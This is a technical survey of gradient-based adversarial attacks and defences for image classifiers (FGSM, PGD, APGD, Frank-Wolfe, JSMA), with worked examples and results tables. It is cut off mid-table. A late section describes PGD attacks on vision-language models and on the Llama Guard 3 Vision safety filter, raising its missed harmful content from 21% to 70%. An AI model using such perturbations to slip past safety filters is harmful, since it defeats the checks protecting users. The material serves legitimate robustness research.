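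Later mathematical work supports the argument for networks with random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) considers inputs of length √d, where d is the number of coordinates. With high probability, the network's output and the length of its gradient are both of order 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. One gradient step of roughly unit length, about 1/√d of the input's length, is therefore enough to flip the output's sign. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to random networks with more layers. Neither proof covers trained networks.

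A network of rectified linear units is linear within each of many regions, and its slope changes where a unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents ExactLine, an algorithm that follows a straight line between two images, finds layer by layer where the units switch, and returns every linear piece along the way. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran it on trained networks, from test images to their FGSM versions. The lines had many pieces, so an image and its adversarial example generally did not lie in the same linear region. They usually also had more pieces per unit of distance than lines in random directions. In one set of normally trained networks, the median ratio between the two was 1.36, though for a quarter of the lines it was 0.99 or lower.

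Neighbouring pieces could still have almost the same slope, so the researchers also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in every piece along the line. The average error exceeded 250%. Networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

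These measurements refute the claim that the network is close to linear all the way from the image to the adversarial example, but they do not show that the FGSM step points the wrong way. The true change in the loss is the sum of gᵢδᵢ, with each gᵢ averaged along the path, so the step succeeds whenever enough of the original slope persists along δ, even if the gradient varies greatly in other directions. The step isn't guaranteed to be the best one within the budget, however. If the loss were linear, repeating the step would gain nothing, but on Kurakin and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network, the repeated form of the least-likely-class attack left 1.8% accuracy at 8/255, against 27.2% for the single step.

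Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. They propose that superposition is a major cause. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. In their small test models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed superposition.

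Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in about 20. Nearly every image is therefore close to every class. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the set's dimension was lower. This correlation fits their account, but a common cause could also explain it. Closeness alone also does not explain why a single gradient so often points to a wrong class.

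### Training on one-step examples

FGSM takes so little compute that new adversarial examples can be generated at every training step, which was impractical with L-BFGS. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to minimise the average of the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version. On MNIST, this cut a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also reduced error on ordinary digits, from 0.94% for the original maxout network to an average of 0.782% over five runs for the best version. Training on two kinds of random noise of the same size hardly helped, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% on FGSM examples. The adversarially trained network was still badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the adversarial examples it misclassified.

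Kurakin and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet, using 50 machines. Training on one-step least-likely-class examples raised accuracy against the same attack, with perturbations of 8/255, from 27.2% to 74.5%, close to the 77.6% on unaltered images. Accuracy against the iterative version of the attack was only 3.0%.

Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on FGSM examples could classify FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones, which they called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient and produces a simple, predictable perturbation, so a network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect vanished when the attack took many steps or did not use the true label. They recommend computing the gradient with the network's predicted label and advise against measuring robustness with attacks that use the true label.

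*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of that explanation, reporting label leaking even when training did not use true labels to make the examples. It proposes instead that adversarial training makes the gradients at an image and at its one-step adversarial version uncorrelated or slightly opposed, so a step meant to raise the loss can lower it. On either account, a good score against FGSM is weak evidence that a network trained on FGSM is robust. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that such networks remain vulnerable to simple attacks, and proposes training on perturbations made for other, already trained networks.

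### Random starts and catastrophic overfitting

For several years many researchers considered one-step training ineffective and used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small sign steps and clips the perturbation to the budget after each. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived FGSM training with a small change. The method starts from a random perturbation with every coordinate between −ε and ε, computes the gradient there, takes one sign step and clips the result to the budget. Wong, Rice and Kolter tested CIFAR-10 networks trained at ε = 8/255 against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

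| Training attack | Step size | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
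| Seven PGD steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

An epoch of this training takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs, since each batch needs one backward pass for the perturbation and another for the weights. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, it was 4.6 points behind PGD training when both used the same techniques for speeding up training, but took less than a fifth of the time. They nevertheless describe it as just as effective as PGD training.

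The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero partway through training. *SORA* (2026) adds that accuracy against FGSM rises rapidly at the same time, so measuring accuracy against the training attack does not reveal the failure. Wong and colleagues recovered 38.86% accuracy in the first case by testing with PGD during training and stopping when accuracy fell. They suggest that the failures happen because the training examples cover too little of the permitted range. A full step from the original image changes each coordinate by exactly ε or not at all, so the network never sees smaller changes.

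Recent explanations concern what the network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the one-step perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that a network learns to associate with a label. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

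*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracked the weights through the collapse. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and closer sampling showed that most of the fall took about 75 batches. Over the critical 100 batches in one run, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%, while the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0, so the single step no longer pointed in a harmful direction. Along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD lost 69% to 77% of its starting value. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to move the weights back.

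### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods using the same architecture, schedule and data. They measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four stronger attacks. The strongest one-step method on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, was LIET, a 2025 method that mitigates collapse by removing label information during training. The table also includes Pan's later method, described below.

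| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |

Plain FGSM training can score 37.28% and still collapse, because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, which can come from before the collapse. In Pan's reruns of plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the collapse came at epochs 19 to 21 of 100. Pan and Yao's statement that one-step methods can surpass PGD training depends on the baseline. PGD without weight averaging scored only 44.33% on CIFAR-10, but with averaging it beat every one-step method in the benchmark on both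 CIFAR datasets. Pan co-authored both LIET and the benchmark, though the code is public.

Pan's own method adds two penalties on the difference between the network's logits for the original image and for its one-step version. It also checks accuracy under PGD after each epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped more than eight points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts too. One collapsed run without the reset kept a high validation score even though it lost its robustness on the test images.

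## Iterative gradient-sign methods: BIM, PGD and automatic step sizes

PGD attacks take many small FGSM steps and recompute the gradient before each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced this idea as the basic iterative method (BIM) in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, and a large fraction did. Later researchers added random starting points, momentum and rules for adjusting the step size.

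### The basic iterative method

Kurakin and colleagues work on the 0-to-255 scale of image files. BIM starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇loss(xₖ, y))),

where α is the step size and y is the true label. The clipping applies to each colour value separately:

Clip(x′) = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′)).

Clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and inside the valid range of 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a value that starts at 250 can range from 242 to 255, and one that starts at 3 can range from 0 to 11.

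Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8, 20 at ε = 16 and 36 at ε = 32. A value whose gradient never changes sign reaches its limit after ε steps, and the few extra steps allow for sign changes. They describe the rule as a heuristic that reaches the edge of the budget with a manageable amount of computation.

BIM has a targeted version that aims at the least likely class for the original image. Like targeted FGSM, it subtracts the sign step. On ImageNet this class is usually very different from the true one, so the attack produces errors such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

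In tests on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 network even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then barely changed until ε = 32 and approached zero only near ε = 128, where people can't recognise the images either. BIM did better than FGSM at budgets below 48 but stopped improving above that. The least-likely-class version of BIM made the network misclassify most images at fairly small budgets.

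Carlini and Wagner give a different formula for the method in their summary of earlier attacks. Their x′ starts at 0, which makes sense only if x′ stands for the perturbation, and they clip each step instead of the running total. A step of α is already smaller than ε, so clipping it has no effect, and the total change could grow with every step. Implementations should therefore use the original formula. The manual for a widely used code library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), wrongly describes the original BIM as aimed at the least likely class, which Kurakin and colleagues present as a separate variant.

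### Two steps by hand

Take an image with two pixels, both at 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, and a network with two classes. Let the margin be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other, so the label flips when the margin falls below 0. Suppose that changing the pixels by a and b gives

margin = 0.5 − 10a + 10 · |b − 0.02|.

Two rectified linear units can compute the absolute value. Raising the second pixel lowers the margin until b reaches 0.02 and raises it after that. The loss rises as the margin falls, so a sign step moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the margin. The budget is ε = 0.1.

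| Attack | Perturbation (a, b) | Margin | Next sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.7 | up, up |
| FGSM, one step of 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | – |
| BIM, after one step of 0.05 | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.3 | up, down |
| BIM, after two steps of 0.05 | (0.1, 0) | −0.3 | up, up |

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image for the whole step, so it pushes the second pixel far past the point where this helps. BIM recomputes the gradient halfway, finds that its sign has flipped for the second pixel, and reverses that pixel's direction. A shorter FGSM step doesn't help, because once b passes 0.02, the gain from the first pixel and the loss from the second cancel exactly and the margin stays at 0.3.

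### Projected gradient descent

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) described a defender who chooses weights to minimise the loss and an attacker who chooses δ for each image, within the budget, to maximise it. They solved the attacker's problem with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimising under constraints. The name refers to descent on the negative of the loss, which is the same as ascent on the loss.

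PGD takes a gradient step and then projects, meaning that it moves to the nearest permitted point if the step went outside the budget. The form of the step and the projection depend on the norm:

- L∞: add α · sign(g) to δ, then cut every coordinate of δ back to the range from −ε to ε.
- L2: add α · g / ‖g‖₂ to δ, then multiply δ by ε / ‖δ‖₂ if its length exceeds ε.

Projecting δ onto the L∞ or L2 ball takes very little arithmetic compared with a pass through the network. The attack must also keep the pixels in their valid range. Under L∞, the two limits together restrict each coordinate to an interval, so clipping to each limit in turn finds the nearest valid point. Under L2, scaling and then clipping gives a valid image but not always the nearest one. Suppose ε = 0.5, the pixels are 0.9 and 0.5, and δ has reached (0.6, 0.8). Scaling reduces δ to (0.3, 0.4), and clipping the first pixel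 at 1 leaves (0.1, 0.4), which has a length of only 0.41. The nearest valid perturbation is (0.1, 0.49), which has the full length of 0.5. Projection onto an L0 limit must instead choose which coordinates to keep.

Under L∞, PGD differs from BIM mainly in its starting point. Mądry and colleagues start PGD at a random point within the perturbation budget and can repeat it from other random points. The attack on an image counts as successful if any run succeeds. The toolbox implements BIM as L∞ PGD without the random start.

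Mądry and colleagues also used restarts to explore the loss around individual images, running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different local maxima. In a broader set of measurements, these maxima were about as far apart as random points in the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. But the final loss values for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better maxima than PGD, and that a network that withstands PGD will withstand every such attack.

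### What extra steps and restarts bought in 2017

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, so an attack needs at most 2 × steps × restarts passes, plus a final label check. Mądry and colleagues tested two networks they had trained against PGD, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Attack | Steps × runs | Passes | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | – | – | 87.3% |
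| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 × 1 | 2 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 7 × 1 | 14 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 20 × 1 | 40 | 45.8% |
| MNIST | None | – | – | 98.8% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 1 × 1 | 2 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD | 40 × 1 | 80 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD | 100 × 1 | 200 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD | 40 × 20 | 1,600 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD | 100 × 20 | 4,000 | 89.3% |

Testing with FGSM overstated the network's robustness on CIFAR-10 by more than ten points compared with 20-step PGD. PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss instead of cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 46.8% after 30 steps. On MNIST, the strongest attack used 50 times as many passes as the plain 40-step run and lowered accuracy by 3.9 points more.

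*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) superseded these figures by attacking Mądry and colleagues' models again with AutoAttack, which combines two new versions of PGD with two existing attacks. The models kept 44.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 88.50% on MNIST. The 2017 estimates were off by less than two points, which fits the conjecture for networks trained in this way. On MNIST, however, the strongest single attack was Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. It left 88.56% accuracy, while the gradient attacks left at least 90.57%, so a model's resistance to gradient attacks doesn't establish how well it resists other kinds. For other defences the conjecture was much more misleading, because plain PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the number of steps.

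### Momentum

One way to steady the path is to remember earlier gradients. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running total:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇loss(xₖ, y) / ‖∇loss(xₖ, y)‖₁, and xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁).

Raw gradients vary a lot in size between steps, so dividing each one by its L1 norm puts them on the same scale. The factor μ sets how long past gradients keep counting, and μ = 0 gives the ordinary iterative method. With T steps of size α = ε/T, the perturbation can't exceed the L∞ budget, so the attack needs no projection.

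In the two-pixel example with μ = 1, the two gradients for the second pixel cancel after the first step, so the pixel does not change. The perturbation becomes (0.1, 0.05) and the margin falls to −0.2, which flips the label.

The main gain was in attacks on networks other than the one used to build the adversarial examples. Dong and colleagues built examples for the Inception v3 ImageNet network and measured how often those examples fooled it and three other networks.

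| Attack built on Inception v3 | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterative FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Repeating the step made the examples stronger against the network they were built on and weaker against the others. Dong and colleagues explain that the plain iterative attack climbs into the nearest local maximum and so "overfits" one model. Adding momentum roughly doubled the transfer rate without extra passes, and the team won both the targeted and untargeted attack contests at the NIPS 2017 conference. The iterative attacks with and without momentum tied on the source network, so these results don't show that momentum improves white-box attacks.

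### How a fixed step goes in circles

With a fixed step size, PGD can keep moving without making progress. In the two-pixel example, the third step pushes the first pixel to 0.15, projection returns it to 0.1, and the second pixel rises to 0.05. The fourth step brings the second pixel back to 0. The attack then alternates between (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.05), although the lowest margin lies between them at b = 0.02. The label has already flipped in this case, but if the original margin had been 1.1 instead of 0.7, the attack would alternate between margins of 0.1 and 0.2 forever. The image would appear robust, even though the perturbation (0.1, 0.02) would bring the margin to −0.1.

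In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that such cycles are common on images where PGD fails to fool the model. The cycles were mostly of length two and on the boundary of the budget. Each step depends only on the current point, so an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same path. Doldo and colleagues therefore store a short numerical fingerprint of every perturbation and stop when one recurs, which gives exactly the same answer as full PGD.

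The experiments covered twelve defended models, with a limit of 1,000 steps and a step size of ε/4. On one ImageNet model, the number of steps for the whole validation set fell from 29.1 million to 2.7 million, while robust accuracy stayed at 58.15%. The reduction in steps ranged from 42% to 92% on ImageNet and from 46% to 96% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it was over 95% for two models and less than 2% for two others, because attacks on those two rarely entered a cycle within the limit.

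Most of the computation in a PGD evaluation goes to images on which the attack never succeeds. The median successful attack took three steps on eleven of the twelve models and two on the twelfth. Doldo and colleagues point out that three popular attack libraries ran every image for the full number of steps because they did not check for success along the way.

Stopping at a cycle saves computation, but it doesn't help on images like the one with a margin of 1.1, where the attack fails because it cycles. An attacker can use the saved steps for new random starts. When Doldo and colleagues did that on seven CIFAR models, with 500 steps in total, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points, and it rose on two models, by 0.01 and 0.03 points.

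### Automatic step sizes

Croce and Hein list three weaknesses of standard PGD. The result depends heavily on the step size. The attack doesn't adapt to the total number of steps, and the loss usually levels off after a few, so running 1,000 steps instead of 100 changes little. It also doesn't adjust to whether the loss is still rising. In their Auto-PGD (APGD), the user chooses only the number of steps, N.

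APGD begins with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole budget in one move. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The step size was not halved at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles. After a halving, the attack returns to the best point found so far and continues from there with smaller steps. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. The next gap is 19%, and each later gap is 3 percentage points shorter, down to a minimum of 6%. With N = 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores widely at first and refines later, and a larger N lengthens both phases.

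In the version of the example where PGD fails, the better of the two alternating points is (0.1, 0), with a margin of 0.1. Halving the step to 0.025 and continuing from there leads to (0.1, 0.025), where the margin is −0.05 and the label flips.

APGD also uses momentum, but in a different form from Dong and colleagues'. It computes the ordinary projected step, moves 75% of the way to that point, adds 25% of the previous move and projects again. Each iteration still takes one forward and one backward pass.

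Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models defended against L∞ attacks. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The exceptions were mainly models with distorted gradients, for which an extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy of 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that did best on the most models.

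Doldo and colleagues dispute the gain, reporting that PGD with a fixed step beat APGD on five of the seven CIFAR models they tested, by as much as 11 points. But their APGD figures look unreliable. For a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, they report 69.35% accuracy after APGD with 500 steps, while Croce and Hein report 61.74% after 100 steps on the model of that name. More steps should not make the attack much weaker, so the difference probably comes from how one team ran the code. Doldo and colleagues' plain PGD result on this model, 62.02%, is almost the same as Croce and Hein's APGD result.

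The step size can also shrink smoothly along a cosine curve. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines this schedule with momentum to make a model so confident about an image that a privacy audit mistakes the image for training data. The paper reports that, in this setting, PGD with a fixed step oscillated and a halving rule like APGD's was less effective. The attack raises the probability of the correct class instead of lowering it, so this ranking may not hold for misclassification.

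### When cross-entropy stops giving a gradient

A better step size doesn't help if the gradient is zero. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The correct class has weight p − 1, where p is its probability, and each other class has weight equal to its own probability. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the weights are about −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying all three logits by 200 leaves the predicted label unchanged, but a computer rounds the first probability to exactly 1 and the others to 0. The weights are then all 0, so the sign of the gradient is 0 everywhere and PGD never moves. Cycle detection would stop the attack at once, and the image would be counted as robust.

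Croce and Hein found that a 100-step PGD attack achieved little against a defended CIFAR-10 model because almost every entry of the model's gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the same attack far more effective.

They therefore proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

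Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 2 and the others have 1 and 0, DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 200 or adding a constant to each leaves it unchanged. DLR is positive only when another class has a larger logit than the correct one. Carlini and Wagner's loss has the same numerator without the division, so its sign also depends on whether the input is misclassified, but its value changes with the scale of the logits.

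A targeted version replaces the largest other logit with that of a chosen class t, and replaces z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Running it against the nine most likely wrong classes gave lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version on nearly every CIFAR and ImageNet model, by up to 12.5 points. Part of that gain may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack used nine 100-step runs per image (1,800 passes) and the untargeted one used five (1,000 passes).

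The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Averaged over the 43 models, changing the loss in APGD from cross-entropy to untargeted DLR lowered robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%. One CIFAR-10 defence with 93.52% ordinary accuracy kept 89.48% under cross-entropy APGD and 0.00% under targeted DLR, while Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 44.75% and 44.28%. Cross-entropy APGD therefore gives a good estimate of robustness for some models and one that is far too high for others, and its result alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

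Untargeted DLR was weaker than cross-entropy on all nine configurations that Croce and Hein tested of defences that add randomness to the network. These attacks averaged 20 gradients at every step to cancel out the noise, which takes 20 times as many gradient computations. Under L2, the choice of loss made little difference. Because DLR is not always better, AutoAttack includes APGD with both losses.

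### Frank-Wolfe attacks

The Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, removes the projection. At each step it finds the point v in the permitted set that would raise the linearised loss most, and moves part of the way there:

δₖ₊₁ = (1 − γₖ) · δₖ + γₖ · v, usually with γₖ = 2/(k + 2).

Frank-Wolfe attacks need no projection, because a mixture of two points inside an Lp budget (for p of at least 1) also lies inside it, though pixels may still need clipping to their valid range. Under L∞, v is ε · sign(g), so the first step, with γ₀ = 1, is FGSM. Under L2, v is ε · g / ‖g‖₂. Under L1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, v puts the whole change on the coordinate with the largest gradient. In the two-pixel example, an L∞ Frank-Wolfe attack goes from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, −0.033) and then to (0.1, 0.033), where the margin is −0.37. The steps shrink by design, so the attack needs no rule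 for halving them.

*A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) adds momentum and proves that the method converges at a rate of order 1/√T after T steps, even though the loss is not concave. It reports smaller distortions and better efficiency than earlier white-box attacks on MNIST and ImageNet. Skipping the projection can account for little of any efficiency gain under L∞ or L2, where projection is a clip or a single rescaling. It could matter more under L1, where projection has no closed formula.

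Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) tested that case in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* and reported very large differences in speed. The table gives the average time per image for single-step attacks.

| Model | FGSM | PGD | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.85 ms | 3.67 ms | 0.0125 ms |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 154 ms | 162 ms | 1.27 ms |
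| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 510 ms | 520 ms | 380 ms |

On ResNet-56, Frank-Wolfe appears 128 times faster than PGD. But it is also 121 times faster than FGSM, which computes the same single gradient and has no projection, so the projection can't explain the gap. A more likely cause is that the Frank-Wolfe runs processed many images at once while the others did not fully use the GPU. Korotkova and Katrutsa mark only their "away-step" variant as timed on single images, and it took 251 ms, much closer to FGSM and PGD than to plain Frank-Wolfe. On the Vision Transformer, where passes through the network take most of the time, the gap almost disappears, with Frank-Wolfe taking 1.94 seconds for five steps and PGD taking 2.09.

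The comparison of attack strength also has problems. With an L1 budget of 64/255, ten Frank-Wolfe steps lowered ResNet-56's accuracy from 94.37% to 92.08%, while ten PGD steps lowered it only to 94.19%. The PGD perturbations changed 2,957 of the 3,072 colour values on average, which suggests that the attack used a sign step, which suits L∞ but works poorly for L1. The ten-step Frank-Wolfe accuracies listed for the Vision Transformer are identical to those for ResNet-56, probably because of a copying error. Five Frank-Wolfe steps lowered the transformer's accuracy only from 97.28% to 97.21%. The experiments do show that Frank-Wolfe produces very sparse changes, altering fewer than three values per image on average.

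### Attacks on vision-language models

PGD needs only a loss and its gradient, so it also works on models that give written answers to questions about images. These models generate the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the whole answer. The attack keeps the question fixed and backpropagates through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels. Each step still takes one forward and one backward pass, but each pass goes through billions of weights.

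Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted L∞ PGD against two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, and measured the drop in accuracy on VQA v2, a set of questions about everyday photographs. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on the original images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger budgets. Fox and colleagues suggest that architecture and training may explain the difference. LLaVA passes image features to its language model through a simple projection layer, while Llama uses a more complex adapter. The models also differ in size and training data, so comparing only two models can't isolate the cause. PGD with a single loss has underestimated the vulnerability of many image classifiers, and it may have done the same for one of these models. Both models ran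 at half precision, which makes small gradients more likely to round to zero.

Safety filters that read images are also vulnerable to PGD. Fox and colleagues cite Meta's 2024 tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens prompts and responses for harmful content. PGD perturbations of 8/255 raised the share of harmful content that the model misclassified from 21% to 70%.

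## JSMA: changing a few pixels chosen from the Jacobian

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is a targeted L0 attack that changes a small number of pixels, usually by as much as the pixel range allows, whereas FGSM and PGD change almost every pixel slightly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced JSMA in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* and argued that it would make attacks much easier on data such as malware files, which an attacker can't alter as freely as images. The attack stops as soon as the network outputs the target label, and fails if it reaches a set limit on changed pixels first.

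JSMA uses derivatives to find the inputs that most affect a network's output. Papernot and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. Its output is 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). The derivative is large between these two points and small wherever either input is close to 0, so an attacker can use it to choose which changes to try.

### Scoring pixels with the Jacobian

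The Jacobian of a classifier is a table with a row for each class and a column for each input value. Each entry is the rate at which one class's output changes as one input changes. An MNIST network has ten classes and 784 inputs, so its Jacobian has 7,840 entries. JSMA chooses pixels using the separate derivatives for each class, whereas FGSM uses the gradient of a single loss that combines the class outputs.

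For a target class t, the attack reduces each column to two numbers:

- aᵢ = ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the target's logit rises with input i.
- bᵢ = the sum of ∂Z_j/∂xᵢ over all other classes j, the rate at which the other logits rise together.

The saliency map S then gives each input a score:

S[i] = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0, and S[i] = aᵢ · |bᵢ| otherwise.

The first condition rejects inputs that would lower the target's logit, and the second rejects inputs that would raise the other logits overall. An attack that darkens pixels instead of brightening them reverses both conditions.

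The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Put every input in the search set.
2. Compute the derivatives at the current image.
3. Score the inputs in the search set and choose the best.
4. Add θ to the chosen inputs, keeping them between 0 and 1.
5. Remove any chosen input that has reached 0 or 1 from the search set.
6. Stop if the network outputs the target label, if the number of changes has reached the limit, or if the search set is empty. Otherwise return to step 2.

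With θ = 1, the attack sets each chosen pixel to 1 in a single step and removes it from the search set, so the change is never undone. Papernot and colleagues found that smaller steps changed more pixels. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, report that steps of 0.1 also changed more pixels but gave smaller L2 distances.

The published algorithm's initial search set includes pixels that are already at 1, and choosing one of them wastes a change. The implementation in the CleverHans attack library removes these pixels at the start.

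### Why the attack scores pairs

Few single pixels pass both tests. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another with a = −0.5 and b = −6. The first narrowly fails the second condition, and the second narrowly fails the first. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which passes easily. The attack therefore scores pairs of pixels p and q:

S[p, q] = −(a_p + a_q) · (b_p + b_q) if a_p + a_q > 0 and b_p + b_q < 0, and 0 otherwise.

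Each iteration changes two pixels, so a limit of Υ percent on an image with n values allows n · Υ / 200 iterations, rounded down. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) also reports better results with pairs than with single pixels for its variants of the attack. Carlini and Wagner report that the success rate drops sharply without the pair search. Larger groups would make the tests even easier to pass, but an MNIST image already has 80 million possible triples to search.

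### A worked example

Suppose an image has four pixels, all at 0, and a network gives classes A, B and C logits of 5.5, 0 and 2. The label is A, and the attacker wants the network to predict B. To keep the arithmetic simple, the logits are linear in the pixels, so their derivatives are constant.

| Pixel | Effect on A | Effect on B (a) | Effect on C | A and C together (b) | Single-pixel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
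| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

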